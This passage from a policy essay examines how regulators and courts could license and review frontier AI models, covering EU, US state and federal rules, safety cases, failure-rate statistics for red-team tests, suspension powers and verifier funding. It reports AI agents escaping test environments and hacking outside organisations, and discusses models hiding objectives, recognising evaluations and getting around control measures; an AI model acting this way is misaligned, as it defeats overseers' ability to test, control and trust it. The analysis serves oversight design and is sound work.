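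The Commission may soon open its first formal cases. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments over the summer and hacked outside organizations. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Smith (2024) warned in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that rules about deployment alone would miss earlier risks, such as the theft of a half-trained model.

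A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's General Court. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase fines, but they review other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, only for legality. Even so, the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, that judges must check whether the evidence behind a complex assessment is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. A judge could therefore ask how many attacks the Commission's testers tried, but probably wouldn't choose between two defensible test methods. As in Latombe's case, the judges would normally consider only the facts as they stood on the day of the decision. A developer that has since repaired its model would have to ask the Commission for a new decision.

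American states require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and give developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Because the developer writes the framework, it chooses its own conditions and can make them easy to meet. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk but drops the earlier bill's outside safety check and shutdown requirement.

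From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, but names no agency to approve them. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will certify such auditors, but developers don't have to hire one.

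The federal government relies on a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows what the auditors must check.

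| Regime | Condition | Who tests | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with no numerical limit | The developer, and the Commission or its experts if they choose | Fines in full, and the legality and evidence of other decisions |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework | The developer | Whether it published the framework, described it truthfully and followed it |
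| New York RAISE Act | Mainly the developer's own framework | The developer | Mainly whether it published the framework and reported incidents on time |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess catastrophic risks, with no numerical limit | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Probably whether the audit took place and the auditor was independent |
| White House accord | Standards due January 31, 2027 | Auditors the companies hire | Almost nothing, unless a company misleads investors or customers |

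Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 of them and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### Writing conditions that can fail

A developer can always argue that its model is "adequately safe", so a condition in those words would almost never fail. More precise conditions can have the same defect. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives, as an illustration, a yearly limit of one in ten million on the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. After *n* years without such an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is about 3/*n*, so confirming by observation that a system meets the limit would take 30 million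 years without one.

The developer would have to argue for such a claim in stages, using a safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe four parts: the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it does, the evidence for them, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

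A safety case would have helped in the Fable dispute because it would have required Anthropic to state before release what its classifiers were meant to prevent. A court could then have tested that claim instead of trying to define failure afterwards.

But safety cases can also give false assurance, because a long and orderly argument may persuade people who lack the skill to find its weak step. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries think they are effective. A regulator could reduce the problem by attaching a test to each of the most important claims and specifying which result would end the permission.

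### Three hundred clean attempts

Suppose a permit requires that an AI system's safeguard against assisting cyberattacks fail in under 1% of attempts. Testers draw 300 attempts at random from a large agreed collection and run each one separately on the version awaiting approval. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Finding no failures therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below 1%.

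Now suppose that one attempt succeeds. The observed rate is 0.33%, which looks comfortably within the limit. But the upper limit *p* on the true rate is the value at which one failure or none would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 + 300*p*(1 − *p*)^299 = 0.05

This gives about 1.6%, so the test no longer shows that the rate is under 1%. It also doesn't show that the rate is over 1%, which would take at least seven failures.

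| Failures in 300 attempts | What the test supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is under 1% |
| 1 to 6 | Neither side's claim |
| 7 or more | The rate is over 1% |

With three failures, a developer could not prove compliance, and a regulator could not prove a breach to revoke the permit. The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the law must state who bears it at each stage. It could reasonably put the burden on the developer at first approval and at every renewal, since the developer can pay for a larger test.

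Good safeguards can also often fail small tests. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 attempts without a failure only 22% of the time. A developer might plan for 473 attempts instead, because a test of that size can support the 1% limit even with one failure, but it must choose the number in advance. If it could run ten separate tests of 300 attempts and submit only the best result, a safeguard that fails exactly 1% of the time would have about a 40% chance of passing. Developers would therefore have to register every test before running it. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

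### Attackers who choose their attempts

These calculations assume the attempts are random and independent, but an attacker looks for the ones that work. Suppose there are a million ways to phrase a forbidden request, and the safeguard fails on 2,000 of them, or 0.2%. The safeguard then has a 55% chance of passing the test of 300 attempts. An attacker who finds one of the 2,000 can use it every time and post it online. For anyone who copies it, the failure rate is close to 100%, although the test result was correct for random attempts.

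Testing against skilled attackers helps, but the statistics must then count each attacker, rather than each attempt, as one observation. If 59 randomly chosen teams each spend a week trying to break the safeguard and all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such teams would succeed. That result doesn't extend to a foreign intelligence service, which is outside the group the teams were chosen from and may have more than a week.

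A tribunal could still decide a good deal:

- It can check that the testers used the right version, made the agreed number of attempts and reported every failure.
- It can have somebody run a reported attack on the current version and watch the result.
- It can compare the time, skill and access that the testers had with what the permit required.
- It can find out whether the developer fixed a reported weakness before its deadline.

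A court can't determine whether a better attack exists than those already found, so a permit that forbids all successful attacks would depend on a fact nobody can establish. A permit could instead require the developer to block each reported attack within, say, 48 hours. The court could check compliance by comparing the times of the report and the fix, then having the attack run again.

### What behavior can't reveal

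Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioral tests can't verify some of what AI rules now cover, such as whether a model has hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden objective and that, if it does, it behaves perfectly in every test. The chance is still 2% after 300 clean tests, or 300,000. If such a model's behavior revealed the objective in 1% of tests, 300 clean ones would reduce the chance to about 0.1%.

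The strength of the objection therefore depends on how well models recognize tests. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can notice when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, and that access to the weights doesn't solve this. Disclosure would have helped a great deal with COMPAS, which was secret but simple enough for a statistician to check.

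One reply is that aviation regulators also rely on tests and safety cases and can't prove that an aircraft will never crash. Seth and Sankarapu accept the comparison with AI for limited claims, such as whether a model can do a particular task or treats groups differently. They reject it for hidden objectives, because physics limits how an aircraft can fail and nothing comparable limits how a frontier model can fail.

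They also suggest looking inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, most alarms would be false, as with the face-matching camera. Only about 9% would be correct, even if the probe caught 99% of deceptive answers. A court could treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but hardly as proof.

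Critics reply that interpretability is too immature for this and might only replace one kind of weak evidence with another. Seth and Sankarapu call the second point the strongest objection to their plan. They propose a voluntary trial in which the results of three methods must agree, an independent body sets the minimum results in advance, and the verifier publishes the outcome even if the methods fail. They think parts of this are feasible now for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

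Other researchers would control what the model can do rather than assess its motives, for instance by having a second system check each action and a person approve the dangerous ones. Seth and Sankarapu answer that statutes often concern the model itself. That is true, but legislators can change the statutes. "No agent can reach the internet without approval" is a much better condition for a permit than "The model has no hidden objectives", because a single unapproved connection in the logs would show a breach, whereas neither side could prove anything about hidden objectives. Such controls could still fail against a model clever enough to get around them, which is a reason to test them regularly and to keep working on methods for examining the model's internals.

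### Who tests, and who pays them?

An outside verifier can't assess much through the ordinary chat window. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving it test records, error data, version histories and interviews with staff, along with logs and complaints from the organizations that use the system. Before testing, the verifier would write down the questions it wants to answer and the evidence it needs. If the developer objected, an arbitrator would decide. Where evidence was still missing, the verifier could report that it could not reach a conclusion, and the developer would gain nothing by withholding the material.

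That last rule works only if an inconclusive report has consequences. Under Illinois law or the White House accord, a developer might receive such a report and continue as before, whereas a permit that requires a positive finding would not allow the release.

Kalkar and colleagues also want each finding to cover only one version of a system in one kind of use. A model that needs an outside check when it screens job applicants may not need one when it helps staff write emails. This fits the facial recognition cases, where the laboratory's good result held at one threshold but not at lower ones.

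Payment is harder to arrange. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would assign the verifiers. American companies already pay fees to support the body that oversees their auditors. Several of the proposal's authors belong to organizations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more demand for it, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

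A common fund wouldn't solve the shortage of qualified evaluators. Many of them also share friends, former employers and assumptions with staff at the companies they check, and a rule against owning shares wouldn't remove those ties.

A regulator could address part of the problem by measuring how well verifiers find weaknesses. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which mix simulated cases into analysts' ordinary work to test them. Suppose a regulator plants 20 known weaknesses in a model and a verifier finds 14. A tribunal would then know that this verifier misses roughly 30% of weaknesses of that kind, which is far more useful than a list of the verifier's qualifications. The tribunal would still not know how many unfamiliar weaknesses the verifier misses.

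### When a permission has to be renewed

An annual audit is too slow for a developer that releases a new model every two months, because five more may come out before the auditor returns. Reviews on fixed dates, which EU courts have required for surveillance, are still useful as a backstop, but updates and incidents need to trigger reviews too.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a test for updates to AI systems that government agencies use. An agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects if an update significantly changed the outcomes, the factors behind them or the people they affect. For measurable effects, the agency would decide before the update how much change counts as significant. A benefits office might require a review of any update that moves the approval rate by more than two percentage points. For a frontier model, a regulator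 could run the same set of dangerous requests on the old and new versions and require a full retest if the failure rate rose.

Comparing overall attack success rates before and after an update can miss important changes. If the update blocks ten attacks that used to work but lets through ten that used to fail, the rate stays the same. A regulator would have to check which requests had different outcomes after the update.

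Medical regulators have a way to avoid reviewing every update. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices describe in advance what changes they plan and how they will test them, then make those changes without a new application. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong but notes that as of early 2025 it hadn't authorized any generative AI device. The approach suits planned changes with known effects, but when a large model is retrained, the changes are often unplanned and their effects unknown.

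The permission could also set out when it expires. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the safety case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and a certain amount of extra training, and the developer must write a new case once it reaches either limit. This helps because users may find ways to make an unchanged model more capable, which a change log wouldn't show.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes putting all this into a digital certificate. Each system would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, externality (its effects on outsiders), control and auditability, and every score would have to reach a threshold for the particular use and country. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of the uncertainty range would also have to reach the threshold. In the example of 300 attempts with one failure, the safeguard blocked 99.67% of attempts,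 but the lower end of the uncertainty range is about 98.4%, so a threshold of 99% would correctly lead to a refusal.

The certificate would name the permitted use, carry an expiration date and let a hospital or an insurer check at any time whether it had been revoked. These are good features, but the scores are much weaker because there is no agreed way to measure alignment out of 100. The formula also defines the risk score as expected harm and requires a high score. Read literally, this would make a riskier system easier to approve, though presumably a higher score is meant to indicate less risk. Each certificate would also carry a digital fingerprint of the evidence, which proves that nobody has altered a report but not that the report was right, so Idaho's 733 records would have passed that check.

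### Stopping a model and starting it again

Someone has to be able to suspend a model within hours if a new attack threatens hospitals or power grids. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator, and he would also give the regulator its own technical staff and computing power. Ordinary American rule-making is far too slow. Caputo describes a recent revision of the limit on fine-particle pollution that changed one number, took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. Regulators would have to set the general rules in advance so that they only need to apply them in an emergency.

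An American regulator would also need new powers from Congress, according to Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They expect companies to argue that restricting a model restricts speech. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval system either way. Much would depend on the approval procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the censor had to go to court quickly and bear the burden of proof. Applying this requirement to AI models would conflict with the rule in safety cases that a system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

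A statute could reduce that conflict by setting a lower standard of proof for the first days of a suspension. An official might suspend a model for up to five days on reasonable suspicion and give written reasons within two. To extend the suspension, the regulator would have to show a tribunal which condition the model had probably breached. The developer would then have to prove that it had fixed the problem, since it knows best what it changed. Under this rule, the Fable order would have reached a tribunal around June 17, while Anthropic and the government were at an impasse.

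The EU already has part of what condition-based authorization would need. The Commission can issue an urgent order keeping a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer broke the AI Act. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the order, but the developer can ask the president of the General Court to suspend it.

A tribunal should also have options other than leaving a model running or shutting it off. It could limit the model to vetted users, disable its ability to run code or return all users to the previous version. Caputo recommends targeted orders for government systems because canceling every decision a faulty system has made could harm millions of people whose cases it got right. The tribunal's first order should usually be to preserve the disputed version and its logs, which might otherwise be lost before the hearing.

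### Should judges review the audit instead?

Caputo thinks judges should ask whether an agency has had its AI system properly audited, instead of trying to decide whether the system works. Under this approach, which Caputo calls "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency documents the system, tests it, monitors it and gets independent confirmation. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as evidence of bias that the audit missed.

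The idea would have improved several of the earlier cases. Idaho had never properly tested its formula, and South Wales Police had only its supplier's assurances about bias, so neither would have earned any deference. Nor would Michael's memorandum on Anthropic, which was written over a weekend without any testing. Caputo writes about the government's own use of AI, but a court could apply the same approach to a regulator's approval of a private model.

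Checking only that a qualified person carried out a documented analysis works less well if the analysis is bad in a way that only an expert would notice. Worden's calculation about Horizon looked thorough, and a judge who made only that check might have accepted it. Fraser rejected it because he examined the reasoning himself. A tribunal with technical members, like the nuclear licensing boards, could examine the reasoning more quickly, provided that the rules let challengers reach a hearing.

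There is also no settled standard for auditing frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues write that the institutions for certifying evaluators and validating their methods don't yet exist. Until they do, it would make more sense for judges to decide how much to defer on each claim separately. A verifier's count of failures in 300 attempts deserves considerable weight if the verifier registered the test and kept the records, but its opinion that a model has no dangerous motives deserves very little. Caputo adds that auditing must become cheaper relative to the complexity of the systems, and he accepts that otherwise the proposal fails and only adds paperwork.

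### When an AI model grades the test

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. The grader's mistakes can greatly change the result. If a safeguard fails in 2% of attempts, the chance that a test of 300 attempts shows no failures is about 0.2%. If the grader misses half of the failures, that chance rises to 4.9%.

As first drafted, the proposed federal Rule 707 would have held machine output offered without an expert to the same standard as expert testimony. A developer relying on an automated grader would then have had to show how often its grades differ from human grades. But the proposal has stalled, and it would bind only federal courts. American agencies can generally accept evidence that a court would exclude. A statute on AI permits could require developers to report how often the grades differ and to have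 people check a random sample of them.

### Evidence that nobody should publish

Publishing a working attack on a model in a judgment would be dangerous, and a developer's weights could be stolen. The EU's rules address these risks by letting a small group of outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's full file on the developer's behalf, under a duty not to share it with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them. For government systems, Caputo would similarly let a challenger's experts see a vendor's secrets under a court order.

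Evidence from intelligence agencies is more difficult, because a government may refuse to show it to any outsider. British courts sometimes appoint security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to represent a party who can't see the evidence. Once they have read it, they generally can't discuss it with that party. This could be a serious handicap in a dispute about AI, since the developer's engineers may be the only people able to notice that a reported attack wouldn't work. The tribunal's own technical members could try to reproduce the attack on the preserved version of the model. That would test whether the attack works without revealing how the agency learned of it, but it wouldn't help establish who had used it.

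### Who may ask for a recheck?

A developer can challenge a suspension but has no reason to challenge an approval. Users, people harmed by the system, and researchers who find a weakness are more likely to know that a condition has failed. The EU lets companies that build products on a model complain to the Commission, which must hear their views before closing a case they started. American courts have usually let regulators refuse to act, as anti-nuclear groups found.

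A permit law could let anyone demand a recheck by submitting a reproducible failure or logs of a specific incident. The regulator would have to answer within 30 days, and the tribunal could review a refusal. The evidence requirement should screen out complaints based only on dislike of AI. But complainants must not have to supply data that only the developer has, which was the difficulty for the groups that opposed the Vogtle reactor. Someone with a plausible but partial case should therefore be able to ask a verifier to run the test.

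A federal court can hear a case only from someone who has suffered or faces a concrete injury. A hospital that lost records to a faulty AI agent would qualify, but a researcher who had found a way past a safeguard and harmed nobody probably wouldn't. That limit doesn't apply to tribunals inside an agency, so Congress could let the researcher bring the evidence there first. If the tribunal decided wrongly, someone with an injury would still have to take the case to court.
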